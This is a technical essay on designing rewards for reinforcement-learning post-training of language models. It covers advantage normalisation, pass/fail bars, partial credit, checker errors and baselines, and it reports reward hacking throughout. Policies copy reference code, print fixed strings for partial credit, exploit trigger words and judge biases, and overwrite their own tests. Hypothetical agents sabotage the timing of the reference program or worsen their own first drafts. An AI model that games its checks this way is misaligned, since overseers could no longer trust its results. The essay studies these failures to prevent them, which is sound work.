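With two outputs, each reward lies half the gap from the mean, and σ is also half the gap. The better output therefore gets a normalized reward of 1 and the worse one −1, whether the scores are 1.1 and 1.3 or 1.1 and 40. Vojnovic and Yun show that the training objective then depends only on how often the policy's output scores higher than one from its previous version. A designer who uses pairs is thus rewarding by rank, whatever the written rule, and all rules that preserve the order without creating ties train the policy in the same way.

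This can change which method the policy learns. In the earlier choice between a careful edit and an ambitious rewrite, the improvement rule favours the rewrite because it occasionally scores 6.0. But when the two are compared in pairs, the edit wins nine times in ten, so GRPO trains the policy towards the edit.

A larger group doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose a group of eight contains seven careful edits and one rewrite. The rewrite's advantage is −2.65 nine times in ten and +2.65 one time in ten, which averages −2.1, because dividing by σ removes the size of the occasional success. Subtracting only the mean gives the rewrite an average advantage of about +0.1, which is consistent with the rule. GRPO is also consistent with the rule once a group is large enough to contain many examples of every outcome, because σ is then nearly constant for that prompt.

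Dividing by σ also changes how rewards interact with a KL penalty. GRPO adds the penalty separately, after computing the advantages, so doubling every reward no longer has the same effect as halving β. The formula that multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(R/β) also doesn't describe GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO converges to a policy that reweights outputs by a function of their expected advantages. To recover the exponential formula, a designer would have to drop the division by σ and change how GRPO estimates the penalty.

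### Other ways to compute an advantage

The main alternatives differ in what they subtract from the reward and whether they then divide the result. The comparison below uses the uncapped improvement rule, which gives the honest result of 1.3 a reward of 0.3 and the hack a reward of 39.

| Method | Advantage | Effect on scale | Honest 1.3 | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (R − group mean) ÷ group σ | Cancels it for each prompt | −0.57 | 1.73 |
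| Mean only (Dr. GRPO) | R − group mean | Keeps it | −9.5 | 29.2 |
| Leave-one-out | R − mean of the other outputs | Keeps it | −12.7 | 38.9 |
| Group mean, batch spread | (R − group mean) ÷ batch σ | Cancels it for the whole batch | −9.5 ÷ batch σ | 29.2 ÷ batch σ |
| Critic that expects 0.2 | R − expected reward | Keeps it | 0.1 | 38.8 |

**Mean only.** Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the division by σ. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives that, for pass/fail rewards, Dr. GRPO's average update is (G − 1)/G times the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. Without the division, the size of a reward matters again, so a cap has its full effect, but so does an uncapped hack. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter, but it also removes a division by answer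 length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of σ.

**Leave-one-out** compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others, so the output doesn't affect its own baseline. With G outputs, each advantage is always G/(G − 1) times the mean-only advantage. With four outputs, every advantage is a third larger, which a lower learning rate would offset.

One version of batch normalisation subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch, which mixes up the difficulty of prompts with the quality of answers. If two answers to an easy prompt earn 0.8 and 0.9 and two answers to a hard one earn 0.1 and 0.2, the batch mean is 0.5. Training then makes even the worse answer to the easy prompt more likely and even the better answer to the hard one less likely. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports that, in document-retrieval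 experiments, query difficulty dominated these updates and training achieved almost nothing. Subtracting only the mean of each prompt's group of answers worked best in those experiments.

*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. This keeps the comparison within each prompt and gives more weight to groups whose rewards differ more. But one outlier can affect every prompt in the batch. Suppose a batch has 1,024 outputs in groups of eight, and honest rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. A single hack with a reward of 39 raises the batch's standard deviation to about 1.2, which shrinks every other prompt's advantages about sixfold, while the hack itself gets an advantage above 25.

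A learned critic doesn't base its estimate on the other attempts in the group, so the hack doesn't immediately make the honest attempt's reward of 1.3 count as a failure. This protection weakens as the policy hacks more often and the critic learns to predict higher rewards.

Many PPO implementations then normalise the critic's advantages over the batch, which brings back some of the same problems. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, explain that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches its best performance, but dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales the remaining noise back up. Subtracting the batch mean can also turn a small positive advantage negative. When they removed this normalisation in a test on 1,460 maths problems, training reward was comparable and accuracy improved on a separate competition set. Their full method, which also keeps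 the critic's predictions within the possible range of rewards, matched or beat Dr. GRPO across their maths experiments with the same total number of outputs.

### What experiments say about dividing by σ

Whether the division helps seems to depend heavily on the type of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise. The division helps when differences in quality are large compared with the noise, but it mostly amplifies the noise when scores are noisy and close together. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a reward model gave the scores, but made little difference with pass/fail maths rewards.

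Other results broadly fit this account. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports that, on graded rewards, training without the division improved faster and reached higher peak rewards, with the advantages multiplied by a fixed factor of 6 to keep them at a useful size. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that removing the division made training more stable and effective on easy data, where rewards in a group are often nearly all the same. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference between normalising by group, normalising over part of a batch and not normalising.

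*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports mixed results on Countdown, a number puzzle. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 0.85 without the division and 0.60 with it. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.84 without it and 0.86 with it.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every non-zero advantage. A comparison that adds or removes this division without adjusting the learning rate may therefore partly measure the effect of update size, although some optimisers compensate for this. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns about the same sensitivity and uses a batch standard deviation to control it.

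### Add several rewards before or after normalising

A designer may want working code that is also short and readable. The simplest approach is to add the rewards and normalise the total, but the total doesn't show how an output earned it. Suppose a group has two attempts, one scoring 1 for brevity and 0 for readability, and the other scoring 0 for brevity and 0.99 for readability. Their totals differ by only 0.01, yet GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem, explaining that when one reward rises as another falls, the shared standard deviation shrinks and noise is amplified. It adds that the reward with the largest scale can dominate the total.

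In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward separately within the group, add the resulting advantages and then normalise the sum over the batch. With this method, the two attempts in the speed and readability example tie at zero. If one of two attempts fails both of two checks, GRPO gives the other attempt the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for passing both as for passing one.

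Separate normalisation can also reduce a hack's advantage if the hack scores badly on another reward. Suppose the four attempts can also earn a reward for readable code, and only the hack fails to earn it. If the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising, the hack still gets an advantage of 1.73. If it normalises first, the hack gets 1.73 for speed and −1.73 for readability, which cancel. Doubling the weight on readability then makes the hack's total clearly negative. The algorithm has to apply the weight after normalising, because GDPO would cancel a weight applied to the reward itself.

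This defence needs a second reward that is lower for outputs that exploit the first. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. An output that exploits one measure loses to a balanced output if its weighted losses on the other measures exceed its gain on that one. Their method had a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat answers, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model. They also changed the reward model and added a controller to detect exploitation, so the higher win rate can't be attributed to normalisation alone.

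The GDPO experiments compare the two orders more directly. Over five runs on a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Adding the rewards and subtracting the mean, without dividing by σ, gave similar accuracy (29.3%), but the model never used the correct format. Leaving out the division by σ is therefore not a safe default when a designer combines rewards.

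With GDPO, the designer still has to decide which reward takes priority. In maths training with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens, models trained with either method quickly learned to write short answers, and correctness dropped at first. Cutting the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

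### Compute the advantages by hand

A designer can find many of these problems in a spreadsheet before training anything.

1. Choose about a dozen prompts, from easy to hard. For each, sample as many outputs as a training group will contain, and add a known or handwritten hack to some of the groups.
2. Read the outputs and mark which ones training should encourage, before looking at their rewards.
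3. Apply the reward rule, then the exact advantage formula from the training code. Libraries differ in details, such as whether the standard deviation divides by G or by G − 1. With several rewards, keep a column for each one's contribution.
4. Compare the signs with the marks. A good output with a negative advantage, or a hack with a positive one, means that the rule and the algorithm together push the wrong way on that group.
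5. Score one unchanged output several times. If its scores vary about as much as the scores in a group, that group's advantages are mostly noise.
6. Replace the hack with an honest output and recalculate, to see how much it distorted the other advantages.
7. Change one setting of the rule and repeat. In the four-attempt example, lowering the cap from 1 to 0.8 changes the honest 1.3's advantage from −0.06 to +0.07. The hack's advantage stays positive, so the designer still has to fix the score.

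## Set a fixed bar

Most open reasoning models are trained with pass-or-fail rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). The reward is usually 1 if a maths answer matches the answer key or a program passes every unit test, and 0 otherwise. Where no key or test exists, as with medical advice, an AI judge can mark the answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. The designer then has to decide whether an answer must meet every criterion to earn a reward or earns something for each one it meets. The choice makes a large difference, because a model whose answers meet each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently, will meet all ten only 11% of the time.

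With a fixed bar, a policy gets no extra reward for inflating its score past the bar. Many developers reduce rewards to 0 and 1 to limit the hacking of checkers, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). But a hack that clears the bar still gets the full reward, and a policy can use extreme means to clear a modest bar. The bar also ignores differences in quality among outputs that pass and among those that fail. An elegant program gets the same reward as a clumsy one that passes, and a program that fails one test in a hundred gets the same reward as a blank page.

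### How much a group of attempts can teach

If an attempt passes with probability p, the reward has mean p and variance p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. If the algorithm subtracts only the mean, this variance is the average squared advantage, so it roughly measures how strongly a task changes the policy.

Groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails teach nothing. With G attempts, the probability of such a group is

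p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass probability | Variance | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 | No signal, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The figures are the same for a task that the policy almost always passes, with p at 0.99 instead of 0.01. GRPO divides by σ, which raises the average squared advantage to 1 in every mixed group, so hard tasks lose most of their influence under GRPO because many of their groups are all failures and give no signal. Larger groups help, but when p is 0.01, going from 8 attempts to 64 takes eight times as many attempts and makes a mixed group only about six times as likely.

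*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer tasks with a pass rate near one half. It states that the distance from the starting policy to the ideal policy under a KL penalty is at least p × (1 − p) ÷ (2β²), where p is the pass rate and β is the strength of the penalty. This expression is a good approximation when β is large, but it fails as a lower bound. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the paper's exact formula gives 4.3, which is below the supposed minimum of 12.5. At that β, the exact distance is greatest at a pass rate of about 10%. The table above and experiments therefore support the preference for middling tasks more strongly than this theorem does.

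### A bar out of reach rewards the rare cheat

Suppose a task is too hard for the policy to solve honestly, and one of eight attempts passes by cheating. That attempt gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, √7 or about 2.65, and the seven honest failures get −0.38 each. If four of those seven had passed, the cheating attempt's advantage would have been only 0.77.

Over a longer run, the mix of honest passes and cheats also matters. A fixed bar rewards both equally, so under the KL-penalty formula training makes both more likely by the same factor. Suppose the policy cheats in 1% of its attempts. If it also solves the task honestly in 20% of them, cheats make up about 5% of the passes. If it solves the task honestly in only 0.1%, cheats make up 91% of the passes, and most of the passes that training adds are also cheats.

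Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, ran into this when training models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's operations on a graphics chip. The reward was 0.3 plus the speed-up if a kernel's output was correct, and zero otherwise. In early runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy frequently copied the PyTorch reference program, sometimes wrapping the copy in error-handling code or inheriting the reference's method. Baronio and colleagues think these copies were often the only attempts with a positive reward, and that normalisation then reinforced them out of proportion. With 16 attempts sampled per task, a lone rewarded copy would have an advantage of √15, or 3.87, whatever its speed.

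They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger base model, but hacking continued in a subtler form. On tasks that asked for several operations to be merged into one kernel, the model merged the simple ones and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. A stricter check then gave 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. With 16 runs of eight revisions each, the final model produced a correct kernel for 82% of test tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B before training. The account supports using both fixes but doesn't separate their effects.

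Lucky passes can do similar damage in maths. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes runs that each trained a model on a single problem, using ten problems from each of three difficulty levels. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some of the hard ones, which the starting model had failed all eight times, reduced it. The rewarded answers to these problems often contained no valid reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model just wrote 40, which happened to be right. Problems that never produced a pass during training had little effect, so the harm came from rewarding the rare passes.

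### Does training on very hard tasks teach cheating?

*We need to RL less*, an online essay, uses this mechanism as a general explanation of why recent models cheat. It argues that developers pick tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which the model usually fails on a single try but passes within 64 tries. It cites research at Anthropic that found activity resembling desperation inside a model facing a seemingly impossible task, and linked that activity to hacking. Training on such tasks would then reward success reached in that state. The essay proposes using tasks that a model passes in about four tries, but it includes no experiment.

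The proposal would not necessarily deprive training of signal. In groups of eight, 88% of groups give no signal at a pass rate of 1 in 64, compared with 10% at 1 in 4. The main objection in the comments is that people won't give up the capabilities that hard tasks produce. One commenter asks whether a lab could make up the loss by training on many more easy tasks, and whether anyone has compared the two pass rates. To illustrate with invented ratios, if each easy task taught a tenth as much as a hard one but caused a hundredth of the misalignment, ten times as many tasks would teach the same amount and cause a tenth of the misalignment.

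Some evidence on finished models fits the essay. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty and with hacks available. Hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. In *SpecBench* (2026), less capable coding agents hacked more, but the size of the task seemed to matter more than the difficulty of any one part. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap used to measure hacking grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

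However, models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) hacked less on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems, apparently because harder problems also made the hacks harder to carry out. Models can also cheat on tasks that aren't hard. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a policy reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound checker, but only 0.6% when the checker also passed wrong answers containing the word "python".

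These results are consistent if difficulty can lower both the honest pass rate and the rate of successful cheating. Cheats then make up more of the passes only when the honest rate falls by a larger proportion. None of the four experiments tests this directly by varying difficulty during training while keeping the same hack available. Until someone does, designers have good reason to read the few passes on hard tasks, but the evidence that easier tasks would remove cheating is weak.

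### Where to put the bar

When the raw score is a number, such as running time, the designer chooses p by choosing the bar. One way is to sample 64 outputs per task from the starting policy and set the bar at a level that between a fifth and a half of them reach. Outputs that reach the bar should also be useful. If even the best of the 64 would be useless to a user, a bar low enough for them to pass would only train the policy to produce useless outputs more reliably, so an easier task is a better choice.

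The bar should also be set where measurement noise rarely decides whether a program passes. Suppose a program's true speed-up is 1.19, the bar is 1.20, and timing errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. The program passes 31% of the time, so a group of eight identical copies contains both passes and failures about 95% of the time, and training then reinforces some copies over others even though they are the same. Timing each program repeatedly and averaging the results reduces the problem.

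### Partial credit for some of the tests

An all-or-nothing reward gives no training signal when no program passes every test. Rewarding each program for the share of tests it passes could be an easy way to restore that signal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, keeping the other settings fixed. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that each trained model solved in a single attempt and in at least one of sixteen attempts.

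| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all tests | One attempt: share of tests | Sixteen: all tests | Sixteen: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Same model, leave-one-out | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made the first model learn faster early in training, but the lead disappeared. With sixteen attempts, the all-or-nothing reward did better in every comparison. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either, and the first model scored 40.4% and 55.3%.

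Partial credit provided plenty of signal, since 47% of the attempts in groups with differing rewards scored between 0 and 1. But Li and colleagues found that much of this signal favored the wrong attempts. They took 392 tasks on which a whole group had failed, and had an AI judge compare each attempt with a correct solution. Some attempts needed only small repairs, while others were on the wrong track because they used the wrong algorithm, ran too slowly or were fitted to the tests. Both kinds appeared on 318 tasks, and on 36.5% of those the best wrong-track attempt passed more tests than the best repairable one. On 57.4% of all 392 tasks, the training update would have encouraged a wrong-track attempt while discouraging a repairable one. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before timing out, and outscored a program that needed one logical fix.

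*Beyond Binary* (2026) reports a similar failure: rewarding the raw share of tests passed, when used alone, did worse than the pass-or-fail baseline. The paper's method, which adjusts for how difficult the tests are and how densely they cluster, did better. Partial credit may therefore work if the designer calibrates it, but the raw share is a poor default.

Rewarding the share of tests passed has one advantage over requiring a program to pass them all when some tests are wrong. In the training data for *X-Coder* (2026), 5.27% of the tests had a wrong expected result. If a problem had 20 tests and the mistakes were independent, an all-tests rule would reject every correct program on 66% of problems. Under a share-of-tests rule, a correct program would still earn about 95% of the reward on average. X-Coder's trained model showed a hacking pattern in 60 of 700 programs, mostly hard-coding remembered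 sample answers, but 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test.

### Several steps instead of one

A designer can also add smaller rewards for stages on the way to a full pass. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 is given in proportion to the tests passed. A program that ignores the question and prints "0" therefore gets 0.6. If the other seven attempts in its group crash, it also gets the maximum advantage of 2.65.

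Rewarding programs for merely running can teach a model to write programs that run but don't solve the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) gave 0.2 to programs that ran without error but printed the wrong output, and 1 to programs that passed every test. During training, the total reward from partial credit grew faster than the total from full credit. The policy often announced a "draft" and printed a fixed string such as "0", and the trained models scored below a comparison model trained without partial credit. Baronio and colleagues likewise tried rewarding kernels that compiled or ran, and got kernels that compiled but were incorrect. An intermediate reward is worth adding only if the easiest way to earn it is also progress towards the goal. Intermediate rewards for speed can meet that condition, since users want each gain in speed.

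Baronio and colleagues had more success with near misses when they let the model revise its work. When the model had one attempt per task, many kernels were one syntax fix away from working but earned 0, and the reward stopped rising after 50 training steps. In later runs the model saw the test results and tried again, up to four times per task. Each attempt earned its own score plus a discounted share of the scores that followed, so a broken kernel that led to a good one got some credit.

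Another approach is to reward each step of the reasoning by how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. The algorithm estimates that chance by generating several continuations from each point, which takes a lot of compute. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that continuations made up 91% of all the text generated. After the same number of updates, the step-by-step reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher than plain GRPO. With the same amount of generated text, plain GRPO could make 584 updates, compared with 50 for the step-by-step reward, and it scored 14.3 points higher. With equal training time, plain GRPO scored 7.8 points higher.

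### Raise the bar over time

As the policy improves, p rises towards 1 and the policy stops learning from a fixed bar. A designer can then raise the bar, or start with partial credit and switch to the full bar later. Li and colleagues tried switching after 256 of 768 updates. The model ended at 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with sixteen, almost exactly the same as when it trained on the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

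*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is more favourable. It reports that a model can start solving coding problems it had never solved before, sometimes after hundreds or thousands of training steps, and recommends a warm-up with partial credit as one way to achieve this. Its problems were synthetic and came in related families, whereas Li and colleagues used a broad mixture. A warm-up may therefore help mainly where the starting pass rate is zero and training stays on one kind of problem long enough. Neither study tested gradually raising the bar on a single numerical score.

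Training on hard problems usually works poorly if it depends on the model solving them by luck. In *POPE* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model earned any reward on only about 6% of hard problems after long training on them. Encouraging more varied outputs didn't make the rest solvable. In a synthetic test in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems and stayed at 0.0% on hard ones.

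The bar can stay fixed while the problem is made easier or the model is given help. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times and rewrote them in easier forms. The model learned from the easier versions and also did better on the originals. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* gave hints that adapted to the policy, and the policy's accuracy on hard problems rose to 99.5% when tested without hints. When the hints always contained the full worked solution, the policy learned to copy the answer, and its accuracy fell to 1%, the level of chance, once the hints were removed.

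### Filter tasks by pass rate

Bae and colleagues kept the bar fixed and changed which maths problems the model learned from. At each step, the 3-billion-parameter model attempted a problem sixteen times, and the algorithm used that problem only if the pass rate fell within a set range. The averages below are over five maths tests.

| Pass rates kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
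| Above 0, below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Only hard or only easy problems removed | 23.8% to 25.9% |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the range of 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average score across five tests from 39.6% to 41.8%. The narrowest range needed many more attempts to fill each batch, which lengthened training. Small gaps in the table mean little, because scores on one of the tests moved in steps of 3.3 points, each of which shifts the average by about 0.7 points.

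Singh and colleagues ran a stricter test, with 54 to 60 repeated runs per comparison and the same amount of generated text. They trained a small predictor to estimate the pass rate from the model's internal state after the model read a problem, so filtering required no extra attempts. They then trained on the six of 24 candidate problems with predicted pass rates nearest one half, plus two random ones. Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another. Picking at random from the same 24 did not produce this gain, but doubling the initial learning rate came within half a point of it, so a designer should tune the learning rate before adding a filter.

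How many hard tasks to drop depends on the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that training on easy and medium problems together beats training on the full set. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the three easiest of five levels did better on level 4 than when trained on all five, with about 45% of the steps. But when Baronio and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on easy kernel tasks, its reward soon stopped rising. Dropping a task permanently also rules out late breakthroughs like those reported in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

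A single group gives a poor estimate of the pass rate. A task with a true rate of 5% shows no passes in 66% of groups of eight, so a filter will often discard it as impossible. *DRIFT* (2026) averages the rate over past groups and gives less weight to passes on very easy and very hard tasks rather than removing those tasks. If the checker is weak, a task that the policy can never solve but can cheat on half the time has a measured pass rate of 50%, so the filter will treat it as ideal. Reading a few passes from each selected task is a quick precaution against this.

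### When the checker is wrong

A checker can pass a wrong output or fail a right one. Write f for the share of wrong outputs that pass and m for the share of right outputs that fail. If the errors are random, a right output earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − f − m

Subtracting the group's mean removes the reward that right and wrong answers have in common, which leaves a signal J times the size it would be with an error-free checker. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker for one maths test failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model checking the same test had an f of 33.6% and an m of 16.2%, for a J of 0.50.

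*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the policy still learns when J is positive, learns nothing when J is 0 and gets worse when J is negative. Its coding experiments with artificial errors reproduced the boundary at 0. In other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey, one Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths test when the rewards for a random 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

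False passes do more harm than false failures at the same J. With J at 0.3, coding models scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. The gap should be widest on hard tasks. If only 5% of outputs are right, passing 10% of the wrong ones (f = 10%) makes about two thirds of all passes wrong, while failing 10% of the right ones (m = 10%) still leaves nine tenths of them.

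Real checkers rarely err at random. When answer-matching programs err, they mostly reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. Four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites of the same answers. One study in the survey corrected such false rejections by sending rejected answers to a small second model, which raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% and added 6% to the time per training step. A checker can also be too lenient. Singh and colleagues first used one that accepted answers outside the required box, and their models gradually stopped using the box. A strict checker prevented this without lowering accuracy.

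Unit tests mostly err by passing wrong programs, but these errors don't always grow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on flawed and repaired test suites. The false passes persisted on the same tasks, but the reward they produced stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi report that training reward was inflated by 8.4 points, while the difference on held-out problems was only 0.2.

The damage is far greater when the policy can find a feature that triggers a pass. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the loss of accuracy depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Language-model judges are especially vulnerable. Stock openings triggered false passes from one judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another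 judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Some Qwen models overwrote their own tests when they had access to them. Alternating a faulty checker with a perfect one prevented collapse only when the perfect one scored every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

Rubrics can fail even when the judge applies them correctly. In one medical experiment in the survey, a weak judge wrongly credited 39% of the newly met criteria early in training and 65% later. This share did not rise in the same way with a strong judge, but other judges who compared whole answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

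## Pay for improvement over a baseline

An improvement rule scores each output relative to a reference result, so the designer doesn't need to find one threshold that suits every task. The choice of reference determines which differences between tasks cancel out and how a policy can earn the reward without doing better work.

### Three results to compare with

The baseline can be an outside reference, such as a human answer or an existing program. If a task is hard for everyone, the reference scores low too, so subtracting its score from the model's removes much of the difference in difficulty between tasks. But if the reference is a slow, badly written program, a model can get more reward for tidying it up than for making a real advance on good code. An agent with access to the reference can also make it worse. Suppose the reference program takes 10 seconds and the agent's takes 9. If the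 agent starts background jobs that slow the reference to 36 seconds, its own program appears to be four times as fast. Timing the reference beforehand, on a machine the agent can't reach, prevents this.

The starting model's answers make a useful baseline because they show how hard each prompt is for that model. They work well with reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary level on each prompt, because subtracting the baseline score cancels that level. The policy also can't tamper with these answers, because the designer sampled them before training. But it can still exploit the reward model. If the reward model favours long answers and the starting model wrote short ones, padding an answer counts as improvement.

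A baseline set from the policy's own recent scores rises as the policy improves, so the target stays within reach. Unless the designer keeps a separate baseline for each task, a mediocre solution to an easy task can beat the baseline while an excellent solution to a hard one falls short. This is also the baseline the policy can influence most. If an agent produces two drafts and its reward is the improvement from the first to the second, it can increase that reward by deliberately making the first draft worse. Drafts that score 2 and 8 earn a reward of 6, while drafts that score 7 and 9 earn only 2.

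### When a baseline changes what the model learns

PPO's critic and GRPO's group mean are baselines too, but the algorithm subtracts them after the reward is computed, to reduce noise. If two outputs receive rewards of 100 and 101, an algorithm without a baseline strongly raises the probability of both and needs many samples to favor the better one. With a baseline of 100.5, it immediately raises the probability of the better output and lowers that of the other.

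A short derivation shows why this doesn't change the goal of training. Write p(y) for the probability of output y, and d(y) for the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. Subtracting the same number b from every reward changes the average update by

−b × (the sum over all outputs of p(y) × d(y))

The sum is the direction that would raise the total probability of all outputs. That total is always 1, so the sum is zero and subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update.

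If the baseline b depends on the output, it has to go inside the sum, and the extra term then pushes the policy in the direction that lowers the average baseline. Training therefore pushes the policy to make its own baseline worse, as the agent with the slow first draft does.

The same algebra applies to the plain improvement rule, R = s − m, as long as the policy can't affect m, so the best policy is the same as for the raw score. The baseline matters once the rule also transforms the difference. Suppose a steady method always scores 6, and a bold one scores 4 or 9 with equal probability. Their average rewards are as follows.

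| Rule | Steady, baseline 5 | Bold, baseline 5 | Steady, baseline 7 | Bold, baseline 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 for beating the baseline, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Difference, capped at 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The plain difference favours the bold method at either baseline. The other two rules favour the steady method when the baseline is 5 and the bold one when it is 7. Under those two rules, a designer who raises the baseline partway through training can therefore change which method the model learns.

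Rewarding improvement as a ratio can also change which policy is best. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds. One method of rewriting it always produces a 5-second program, while a second method produces a 2-second program half the time and a 10-second program otherwise. The first method has the better average running time, 5 seconds against 6. But its average speed-up (old time divided by new time) is 2, against 3 for the second, so a reward equal to the speed-up favours the method that is slower on average.

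Dividing a score by a fixed baseline is safer on a single task, since it only rescales the rewards. Across tasks, it gives more weight to those with low baselines, unless the algorithm normalises each task separately, as GRPO does. For example, one extra point adds 0.5 to the reward where the baseline is 2 and 0.1 where it is 10.

### Compare with the starting model

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to chat models. Before training, the starting model generates up to five answers per prompt, and the reward model scores them. During PPO training, the reward for each new answer is its score minus the average score of the earlier answers to the same prompt.

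The method generally beat ordinary PPO, but the margin is uncertain. On one set of dialogue prompts, one automatic judge preferred the contrastive model's answers 54.4% of the time and another preferred them 77.2% of the time. The first judge's rate fell to 49.2% when training used only one baseline answer per prompt, so the method needs several. In a separate test with a Mistral model, attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 4.3% of the time after contrastive training and 11.6% after ordinary PPO. The two versions scored almost the same on a general chat test.

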